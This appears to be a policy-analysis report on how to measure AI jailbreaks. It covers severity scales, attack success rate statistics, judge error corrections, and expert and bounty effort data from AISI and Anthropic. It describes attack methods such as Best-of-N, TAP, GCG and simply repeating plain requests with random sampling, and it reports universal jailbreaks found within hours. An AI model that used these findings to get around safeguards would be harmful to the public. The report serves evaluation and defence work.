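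The severity of a jailbreak also depends on whether assessors count a rival's jailbroken model as an existing tool. In July the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but the testers broke Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each. If assessors count those two jailbroken models, one company's weak safeguards lower the severity of jailbreaks in everyone else's products. Counting them may accurately reflect an attacker's real options, but it gives developers a poor incentive.

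The Amazon report's score on this scale depends on the facts originally in dispute. Capability gain is zero, and the finding is CJS-0, if other models offer the same help, but it could be as high as 4 if the technique gave access to the abilities of Mythos. The other three dimensions can't settle which is right. The scale also somewhat suits the company that proposed it, which was accused of ignoring a serious jailbreak and whose own account of the facts leads to a score of zero. The rule is sound, but someone other than the developer needs to score capability gain.

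Even independent experts may find that difficult. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes an exercise in which nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI changes the risk in one attack scenario. They gave estimates before and after discussing their disagreements, and differed widely in how confident they were. A single digit for capability gain would hide that uncertainty.

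### Lessons from scoring software flaws

The security industry has long used a similar tool, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. An analyst answers multiple-choice questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs a password and how much damage a successful attack does, and a formula turns the answers into a score. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, considers what AI companies can learn from two decades of such scoring.

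The options on each dimension are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them, like places in a race. Adding such ranks assumes distances that nobody has measured. In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University raised this objection to the CVSS formula and called for its justification. They also objected that organizations use the score to measure risk, although its designers meant it to measure technical severity.

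Anthropic's decision to add the scores could be defended if each point multiplied the danger by the same factor on every dimension. Adding points would then be equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, and expected harm is a product of such quantities. But suppose that a point of capability gain multiplies the danger by ten and a point on any other dimension doubles it. The bypass in the industrial software example then comes to 10⁴ × 2 × 2, or 40,000 units of danger, and the bypass for beginners to 10 × 4 × 4 × 2, or 320. Both total 6 points, but the first is 125 times as dangerous. The draft defines its points in words, so nobody can tell how close these assumed factors are to the true ones.

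Consistency is another problem. Wunder and colleagues, in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), surveyed 196 CVSS users and later asked 59 of them to rate the same flaws again; 68% of the 59 gave different severity ratings. Jailbreak assessors would have less stable evidence to work from, since a model's behavior varies between attempts and the baseline changes with every new release. Before relying on a CJS level, a regulator should want to know whether two teams working separately would assign the same one.

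Security specialists responded to the weaknesses of CVSS by building tools for narrower purposes. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, and its makers can check the estimates against what attackers then do. An equivalent for jailbreaks would require records of which bypasses criminals actually use, and developers hold most of those. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a series of questions that lead to an action, such as repairing a flaw immediately or waiting for the next scheduled update. That approach would suit a regulator better than a summed score, because each answer would have a visible effect on the decision. The CJS draft does not link its ratings to government decisions. Anthropic says only that it will itself begin preliminary countermeasures as soon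 as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and that it will have a team monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

### Proposals for the next incident

The CNAS commentary, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), came out on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. It assumes that jailbreaks are inevitable, concludes that the government should prepare to judge them, and makes four recommendations. CAISI and the National Security Agency would meet model developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The two agencies would also run a permanent process for receiving jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, try it on other companies' models, assess its severity, share the findings within the government, and decide what to make public.

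CNAS proposes four dimensions of jailbreak severity: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality and unlocks correspond roughly to breadth and capability gain in Anthropic's draft, and diffusion covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. Depth is a useful addition because it separates a jailbreak that works for a single answer from one that lasts through a long conversation or hours of independent work by an AI agent. A cyberattack usually takes many steps, so a jailbreak that fails after one answer helps an attacker much less.

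The last recommendation is to match the response to the severity. The options for the model range from fixing the one jailbreak to cutting off public access, with broader safeguard changes and identity checks for users in between. Officials could also help likely victims strengthen their defenses, which also protects them against attackers who use other models. CNAS doesn't say which severity calls for which response, so its scheme would still leave much to judgment.

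The most valuable part of the CNAS proposal is the order of the steps. Government testers would have reproduced Amazon's finding, varied it and tried it on rival models before Commerce chose a remedy. In June the government ran its own tests, but Anthropic presented its comparison with other models while officials were already deciding on the controls, and failed to persuade them. A few days of testing would have given both sides the same facts to argue about, though it might not have ended the disagreement.

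A permanent process in government would also reduce the developers' control over what happens to a report. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and his co-authors complain that companies listen to outside testers but contest the severity of what they find, set their own timetables for fixes, and don't guarantee that they will act at all. A shared severity scale might shorten those arguments, but it wouldn't end them while the company whose product failed also assigns the score.

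On November 10 Ferreira reported, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026), that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks by the capability they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria closely resemble three of the four dimensions in Anthropic's draft. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. That makes it better placed to maintain such a scale than one party to a dispute, although its members sell the products whose jailbreaks the scale would grade.

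## Attack success rates from automated testing

The public doesn't know how many of the attempts Amazon's researchers made on Claude Fable 5 failed. Automated tests count failures as well as successes. A program sends a model hundreds or thousands of prohibited requests, a judge decides which answers count as successful attacks, and the tester publishes the percentage that succeeded, called the attack success rate. These rates take little effort to produce and look easy to compare.

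An attack success rate depends on several choices by the tester. The tester chooses the requests, often from a public collection such as HarmBench, and then the attack method and the number of attempts on each request. The tester also chooses a judge, which is now usually another AI model. Finally, the tester needs a rule for aggregation, which means turning the results of many attempts into one verdict per request. If 100 attempts on each of ten requests produce one success per request, the rate is 1% for a tester who counts successful attempts and 100% for a tester who counts requests with at least one success.

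Published attack success rates normally count requests, so they give the share of an attacker's goals that succeed rather than the share of attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls the term "attack success rate" misleading for this reason. Its review of the research literature found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. A regulator may have to ask the developer which rate it has reported.

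### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, ask when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. They begin with what they call a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

- a success criterion *s*, an ideal rule for which answers count as harmful, such as an expert's ruling on whether an answer breaks a written policy;
- a goal distribution *D*, the range of harmful requests of interest and how likely each one is;
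- conditions *C*, meaning the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

Together these define the estimand, α, which is the probability that a single attempt at a request drawn from *D*, under conditions *C*, gets an answer that meets *s*. Testers cannot observe α directly, so they estimate it using a judge to approximate *s* and a finite list of requests to represent *D*. The accuracy of the published rate depends on how closely the judge matches *s* and how well the list represents *D*.

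Comparing two rates then requires conceptual coherence, meaning that the two estimands are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that each rate measures its own estimand accurately. In the paper's drug trial example of coherence, comparing three-year survival on the old drug with two-year survival on the new one would be worthless however many patients the researchers enrolled. Validity would fail if the hospital had recorded some of the dead patients as alive. A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, so it doesn't protect against either problem.

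### One attempt or many

The paper's main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported that an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests to Meta's Llama 2, compared with 31% for an attack called GCG. For GCG, they took one answer per request. For Generation Exploitation, they collected 392 answers per request, used a scoring program to pick the most promising one, and checked whether it succeeded. The 89% figure is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of the 392 answers succeeded.

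If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, that is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. An attack that fails 99 times out of 100 would therefore score 98% under the counting rule that Huang and colleagues used for their own method. Their attack may still be better, but comparing the two percentages can't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest scoring GCG on the best of 392 of the variants it generated along the way.

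Several different quantities go by the name of attack success rate. These four matter most for safeguards:

| Rate | When a request counts as unlocked | What the rate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | The only attempt succeeds | How often a casual attempt works |
| Best-of-*K* | At least one of *K* attempts succeeds | How often a persistent attacker gets an answer |
| Best single method, new requests | The method that did best on other requests succeeds | How much one shared jailbreak would unlock |
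| Best single method, same requests | The method that did best on these very requests succeeds | The same, but too high |

The best method's measured success rate is too high because the method ranked first partly by chance. If a tester tries 100 methods on the same 50 requests, and each method has a true success rate of 10%, the top method will typically score about 22%. A developer or critic who wants to claim a universal jailbreak should retest the top method on new requests.

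The best-of-*K* rate can also change while the one-shot rate stays about the same. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the Llama 2 test with 100 requests, under 49 settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. A single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all of them, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but moved others from practically no chance to a small one. Repeated attempts turn that small chance into a large one, which raised the best-of-49 rate.

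For example, two safeguards could each have an average attack success rate of 1% per attempt across the same 100 requests. With the first, every request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, so 100 attempts on each will unlock about 63 of them. With the second, one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, so only one will be unlocked however many attempts are made. A regulator who sees only the one-shot rate can't tell these safeguards apart. The first has a general weakness that attackers can exploit by retrying. The second has a single gap that the developer could probably close quickly, though it would matter a great deal if that request concerned a nerve agent.

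Putting the average rate into the formula gives 63% in both cases, so this method can badly overstate the effect of repeated attempts. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a paper on how language models reason, attributes this error to Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to correct it by applying the formula to each request separately and then averaging the results. This requires the number of successes on each request, which a headline percentage doesn't include.

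Repeating a plain, undisguised request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods on eight models, allowing each method about 50 attempts per request but giving the plain requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests to the smallest Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, with sampling set to be very random, and got at least one answer judged a success for 83% of them. The best of the 17 attacks had succeeded on 88% of requests to that model, and most had succeeded on fewer than 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but most of the methods may add little to what repetition achieves. This should worry a regulator more than a clever attack would, because repetition takes no skill. However, the model dates from 2023, and the test didn't include the classifiers and account bans that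 a company can use with a model it hosts.

### Requests that break no rule

The list of requests is another weakness of the 83% figure. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories that companies' usage policies forbid. Those on adult content include a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how adult websites' subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that answering such questions would not violate any reasonable reading of the policies. Without any attack, models answered 31% to 52% of the full list on the first attempt, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% of the requests in some categories.

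They also checked each of the ten requests on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one request and clearly not for two, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests only asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, rather than asking it to do so. Yet Chu and colleagues had concluded from this category that attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition.

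A list about weapons can fail in the same way if it includes questions that any textbook answers, because the success rate will then be high but a poor measure of danger. A list can also fail in the opposite way, by being so crude that every model refuses all of it. Since nobody calibrates difficulty across subjects, a rate of 60% for fraud and 20% for chemical weapons may only mean that the fraud questions were easier. The comparison would be fair if both lists were random samples of what users ask. A regulator can deal with most of these problems with little effort by having a specialist read fifty of the requests.

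### Equal budgets and larger ones

In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (August 2026) proposed comparing attacks that are allowed the same number of target calls, where each call is one answer from the model under test. They chose this unit because every attack needs target calls, outsiders can count them, and companies limit them through quotas and account bans. They report a curve rather than a single percentage, showing the share of requests unlocked after one call, two calls and so on up to 100.

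Which of two attacks appears more dangerous can depend on how many calls the tester allows. In a test of 200 HarmBench requests on a small Llama 3.1 model, an attack labeled TAP succeeded on 60.5% of the requests after five calls, compared with 43.5% for one labeled Best-of-N. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%.

A regulator can also use the curve to connect the test to a company's monitoring. If a company closes accounts after about ten blocked requests, the rate at ten calls describes an attacker with one account much better than the rate at 100 does. The rates at higher call counts become relevant if the attacker can open new accounts. The tests by He and colleagues, however, stop work on a request at the first answer the judge counts as a success, so each additional call is another chance for the judge to count a failure as a success.

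Real attackers may make far more attempts than a tester can afford. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the rate after 1,000 attempts per request from a test with 100. They assume that the chances of success on different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under that assumption the share of requests still locked after *N* attempts shrinks in proportion to *N*^−α, where α (here unrelated to the estimand above) is a number fitted to the test data. From a test with *n* attempts per request, the prediction is

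rate at *N* = 1 − (1 − rate at *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α.

If 100 attempts unlock 60% of the requests and α is 0.3, then 1,000 attempts would multiply the share still locked by 0.1^0.3, or about one half. That share would fall from 40% to about 20%, so the predicted success rate is about 80%.

Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, these predictions missed the true rate by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The simpler method uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate, so if 100 attempts at a request all fail, it predicts that no later attempt will succeed. Its forecasts are therefore too low, whereas forecasts based on the overall average are too high.

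*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) challenges the beta assumption with results that no single beta curve fits, because some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and a long tail succeeded rarely. Many never succeeded in 100 attempts, so the researchers added a separate group of requests with a chance of exactly zero. This choice makes a large difference to long-run forecasts, since a plain beta curve implies that every request eventually succeeds, while the modified one implies a ceiling on the share that ever do. A test of 100 attempts can't show which is right, because a request with a one in 10,000 chance of success per attempt will fail all 100 attempts 99% of the time. Feng and colleagues have good evidence for a tenfold extrapolation on the same requests with the same attack, but a forecast for a million attempts would depend almost entirely on the assumed curve.

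In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, extrapolate over the number of different queries. Each query has some probability of drawing out the harmful answer, and most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. They measured these probabilities on a small set of queries, fitted a line to the ten highest after a transformation, and extended it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

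A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is crude but still useful when the alternative is a test that found no failures and gives no forecast. The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries and that attackers don't adapt, but determined attackers do. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of particular words in an answer, which is only a proxy for useful help, and they used Claude models from 2024.

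### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss real successes and can count failures as successes. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognizes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. (The FPR is different from a safeguard's false alarm rate, which concerns legitimate requests.) The two rates link the measured rate to the true one:

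measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

If a safeguard fails on 0.5% of requests and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.02, the measured failure rate is 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.995, or 2.4%. That is almost five times the true rate, and about four in five of the counted successes are false positives. If the true rate were 80%, the same judge would produce a slight underestimate of 72%. False positives therefore matter most for strong safeguards, because nearly every answer is one the judge could wrongly count as a success.

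Repeated attempts make judge errors matter much more. If a model never gives harmful help, but the judge independently miscounts 2% of its answers as successes, about 87% of requests will have at least one counted success after 100 attempts each. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which models how success grows with repetition, examined the 20 requests that were hardest to unlock and found that almost all the counted successes were false. These false successes made up about 1.4% of answers. For the same set of answers, the success rate per attempt was 4.4%, 0.3% or 0.12%, depending on the judge or combination of judges.

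*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the largest comparison of automated judging with human labels. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open-weight models and had people label 6,642 answers that one automated judge had counted as harmful. The people agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%). Four other automated judges did little better than chance on a subset balanced between harmful and harmless answers. On one small model, Best-of-N looked like the strongest attack before the researchers corrected for false positives and like the weakest afterwards.

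The coin-flip comparison makes the judges look much less accurate than they would be over a whole test, because the sample contained only answers that had already convinced one judge. A normal test also includes thousands of plain refusals, which any judge can recognize. But the success rate counts only the answers that convince a judge, so the 22% is the more worrying result. Using a panel of judges did not solve the problem, since on some requests nearly all the judges agreed and were wrong. The researchers recommend collecting several apparent successes on each request instead of stopping at the first.

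Even the human labels overstate how often the model gave useful help. The labelers scored whether the model had tried to comply, so an answer could count as harmful even if its code would not run or its instructions would fail. That is a sensible way to study whether a model refuses, but to estimate harm, a chemist or a security engineer would have to check whether the answer was right.

With known error rates, a tester can turn the formula around:

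true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to AI judges, estimating the two error rates from a calibration set of human-labeled answers. In the example, (0.0244 − 0.02) / 0.88 recovers the true rate of 0.5%.

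When the true rate is low, a small error in the estimated FPR can greatly distort the corrected rate. If the tester had estimated the FPR as 1.5% instead of 2%, the corrected rate would be 1.1%, more than double the true rate. An estimate of 2.5% would give a corrected rate below zero. To estimate the FPR to within half a percentage point, the tester would need people to check about 3,000 failed attacks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close together. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, the correction multiplies any error in the measured rate by ten.

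In another method, called prediction-powered inference, people label a random sample of the test's own answers. The tester then adds the average difference between their labels and the judge's to the judge's overall rate. If the judge reports 2.4% on the whole test and 2.5% on the sample, while people find 0.6% on the sample, the corrected rate is 2.4 − 2.5 + 0.6, or 0.5%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) points out that this method doesn't need an unbiased judge, because the labeled sample shows how the judge errs. However, it needs new labels for each test. Rogan–Gladen lets a tester reuse one calibration set for several models, but only if the judge makes the same errors on all of them.

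That condition often fails. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge correctly classifies about 80% of each model's answers. One model still scores 60% and the other 46%, because the judge overcounts successes for the first and undercounts them for the second. They also cite real tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which changing the judge reversed the ranking. With a rule-based judge, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made Haiku look safer. With a judge built on ChatGPT, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

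The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* notes that some studies suggest AI judges give higher grades to longer answers and to answers from their own family of models. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), the Institute's technical paper, fits a regression that estimates the judge's biases and the models' performance together. It models each score as depending on who graded the answer, which model wrote it, how long it is, and whether a particular judge favors a particular model. The regression gives a range of plausible values for each effect, so a reader can see whether an apparent difference between two models remains after accounting for the judge. All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but provide no evidence about any existing judge. The method also requires human grades for comparison.

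Developers who choose their own judge can also influence the result without falsifying anything. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) finds that two common families of judge are unreliable in partly opposite ways, and warns that policymakers who rely on the scores unknowingly inherit the judge's blind spots.

### How many trials a test really contains

The earlier figure, that about 300 requests without a success give an upper bound of 1%, comes from a shortcut called the rule of three. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*.

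Automated tests rarely consist of independent trials. Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts on each of 50 requests, and all 1,000 fail. The rule of three seems to give a bound of 0.3%. But attempts on the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so the twentieth refusal of one request adds much less information than the first refusal of another. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, quotes the standard adjustment from survey research, Kish's design effect:

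design effect = 1 + ρ × (attempts per request − 1).

The correlation ρ is 0 if results for the same request are no more alike than results for different requests, and 1 if all attempts on the same request have the same result. With ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 19, or 10.5. Dividing 1,000 by 10.5 leaves about 95 effective trials, and the upper bound rises to roughly 3%. Combining the two formulas gives an approximation, but the size of the change is about right.

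Further attempts on the same requests add little information. At 1,000 attempts per request, or 50,000 in all, the effective number of trials is only 100, whereas 1,000 attempts spread over 1,000 unrelated requests would count as 1,000 trials. A test with no successes gives no information about ρ, so the tester has to take a value from tests in which some attacks worked. Repeated attempts are the only way to estimate a best-of-*K* rate, but the unit of evidence for that rate is the request, and the example contains just 50.

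Requests can form clusters too, for instance if ten of them ask about the same toxin in different words. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for such clusters, and notes that a perfectly correlated cluster counts as a single observation. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, resamples whole clusters when it estimates uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual textbook confidence interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. When no attack succeeds, the textbook formula gives a margin of error of zero, however many attempts the tester made. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* offers a Bayesian alternative that models the layers of a test, such as attempts within requests.

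### Partial success

Most attack success rates reduce a graded outcome to a yes or a no. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judging methods, using human labels of "failed", "partially successful" and "successful". When it needs only two categories, it counts partial successes as successes. One of the six methods, JADES, scores answers and sets its cutoff for success at 0.25, although it puts the line between partial and full success at 0.75. An answer that scores 0.3 therefore adds as much to the success rate as one that scores 0.95.

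An average score keeps more information than a success rate. He and colleagues report both, using a rubric called StrongREJECT that scores whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. But an average of 0.3 could mean that 30% of the answers are complete and the rest are refusals, or that every answer is a vague sketch. An attacker would get real help in the first case and perhaps none in the second. It is better to report the share of requests at each score, along with how many different kinds of request got past the safeguards at least once. Convincing answers may also be wrong, and the AI model that applies the rubric may not detect the errors.

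An attacker usually needs many correct answers in a row to complete a complicated task. If a jailbreak gets useful help with each step 80% of the time, the chance of getting through ten steps is 0.8^10, or 11%. A jailbreak that works on most single questions may therefore be nearly useless for a long task.

The 11% assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't retry. With one retry per step, the chance of completing each step rises to 96% and the chance of completing all ten rises to 66%. If the steps all succeed or all fail together, because the jailbreak either works in a given conversation or doesn't, the chance of completing all ten is 80%. It is also 80% for an attacker who already knows how to do nine of the steps. Retrying helps only people who notice that a step has failed. A hacker finds out in seconds that code doesn't run, while someone growing a pathogen may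 discover an error after weeks in the laboratory, or never. So the same 80% success rate is more alarming for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, at least in this respect.

### Rates that hold outside the test

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes between a model's performance on a fixed set of questions and its expected performance on the wider population of similar questions. This distinction applies to all these figures. The second estimate needs a wider margin of error because the questions are a sample. NIST found pairs of models whose scores differed significantly on the fixed set but not in the wider population. For safeguards, the wider population is nearly always the one that matters, and a hand-compiled list of questions is not a random sample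 of it.

Among the results of automated testing, a high success rate that people have verified generalizes best beyond the test. If a named method gets a model to answer 60% of weapons requests within 20 attempts, and specialists confirm that the answers are correct, then anyone who knows the method and has 20 attempts can do about as well on similar requests until the developer changes the safeguards. Attackers may do better with other methods, so the rate is a lower bound. It supports an order to fix the safeguard, but not a conclusion about added harm.

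Comparing attack success rates before and after a fix is also fairly reliable if the tester uses the same requests, number of attempts, attacks and judge, because poorly chosen requests or a lenient judge then affect both figures. The comparison can still be misleading if the fix changes the style of the answers. For example, a model that replaces refusals with long, harmless explanations may have a higher measured success rate if the judge scores long answers as compliance. As with Anthropic's 99% figure, the improvement applies only to the attacks in the test.

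Low attack success rates generalize worst to other attacks. In a comparison by He and colleagues, an attack called Rainbow Teaming unlocked none of 200 requests on one version of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, with 100 calls for each request. The attack's best-of-100 rate is therefore below about 1.5% by the rule of three, even if each request counts as only one trial. Another of the 11 attacks unlocked 97% of the same requests on the same model, so the bound for Rainbow Teaming can't be used as an estimate of how well the safeguard resists other attacks. A developer who reports a rate near zero has shown that the attacks in its test fail. To treat the model as well protected, a regulator needs separate evidence that real attackers would have nothing better, such as many hours of failed attempts by experts who were free to invent their own methods.

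## Attacker effort measured by expert testers and bounties

Experts who search freely for a bypass can invent new attacks, drop the ones that fail and improve the ones that nearly work, as a determined attacker would. Their search provides a measure of attacker effort, which is often more useful to a regulator than an attack success rate because threat models usually describe attackers by their persistence and resources. A regulator can't tell from a success rate of 0.5% whether someone with a free weekend would get through, but can judge this much better from a record of how long skilled people searched and what they found.

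Testers report effort in expert hours, attempts, money or skill. Expert hours leave out time spent building tools beforehand. Attempts are easy to count, but a program can make far more in an hour than a person typing. A money total can combine labor and computing, but only at assumed prices. Skill is usually described rather than measured, for example by saying whether the testers reused a public attack or had to invent one.

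### Timings from the UK AI Security Institute

The best-known figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The Institute's testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tried to break, so they compared systems by how long it took to find one.

Its main comparison is between two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on the first system, but more than seven hours to break the second, which required a new attack. A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

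One search on each of two systems is too little evidence for that description. If a tester's chance of success stays the same in every hour of a search, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio of search times runs from the observed ratio divided by 39 to the observed ratio multiplied by 39. For an observed ratio of 40, the true difference could be anything from almost none to about 1,600-fold. The two times also measure different things, since the tester spent the 10 minutes copying an attack that somebody else had discovered and the seven hours discovering one.

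The Institute itself warns that "model compliance may not be indicative of risk", because compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. It also reports that its universal jailbreaks extract information almost as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards. This partly addresses the concern about accuracy, but not whether a novice could use the information.

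Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, called time-to-attack "a pretty rough metric" in a talk that FAR.AI published. Davies (2025) also reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. Because companies' models differed tenfold at about the same date, some of the 40-fold difference over six months may be due to which two systems the Institute compared rather than to progress.

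Open-weight models were much easier to break than well-defended closed ones, because anyone who has the parameters can easily remove trained refusals and switch off the other safeguards. The Institute found almost no correlation between a model's capability, measured by a science test, and its resistance to attack. It attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much work companies put into their defenses. A regulator therefore can't infer the strength of a new model's safeguards from its abilities, or from the strength of the same company's safeguards against another kind of misuse.

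In spring 2026 the Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks for AI agents. The earlier figure of seven hours was for biological misuse, then one of the best-defended areas, so the lower figure doesn't show that safeguards got weaker. If cyber requests were among those that took 10 minutes in 2025, six hours is a considerable improvement.

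The security company Penligent, summarizing OpenAI's system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, reports that the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the July 2026 launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones reported to it, and the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, which would cost more than $1.4 million at an assumed $2 per GPU hour. So a company can spend heavily on its own search and still leave jailbreaks that a few experts can find within hours.

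### Anthropic's bounties

A bounty program pays outsiders to find flaws, so it can draw on many more people than a government team has. Anthropic has published the most detailed results, from tests of its Constitutional Classifiers. It trains these classifiers on examples generated from written rules about what the model may and may not discuss.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first bounty. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 took an active part over two months. Each had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of the unsafeguarded model's answer. The top prize was $15,000, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in all, some of it for incomplete successes.

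None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When answers had to be fully detailed, the best participant answered six of the ten across all their reports. Willison, a software developer and blogger, objected at the time to making a single universal jailbreak the goal, since a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also expose a worrying gap. The payments did reward such partial results, but Anthropic's headline was that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

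Even that zero depended on excluding one report that seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. Excluding the report is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a regulator is concerned with the whole product, and an attacker could have exploited the error.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it. Anthropic then built an improved version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In February 2025 it invited the public to attack a model with the new safeguards, using eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Four people got through all eight questions, all in the last two days of the seven-day test. They shared $55,000, and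 Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one.

Participants in the public challenge found what those in the bounty had not, but the conditions differed. Challenge participants could have an automated grader check each answer immediately, while bounty participants usually got one round of feedback and one retry. The improved safeguards also had to let far more through. Anthropic says the challenge was easier than a real attack, because a criminal has no grader and because the company left the classifiers unchanged all week.

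Luck could also explain the difference. Anthropic's average estimate for the first bounty is 4,720 hours. If the true rate in both tests was one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, testers would still have a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours.

The successor study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), compares four designs, each attacked by paid testers. An attack is "high-risk" if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of the unsafeguarded model, and universal if it gets answers to all eight.

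| Design | Attempts | High-risk finds | High-risk finds per million attempts | Universal finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

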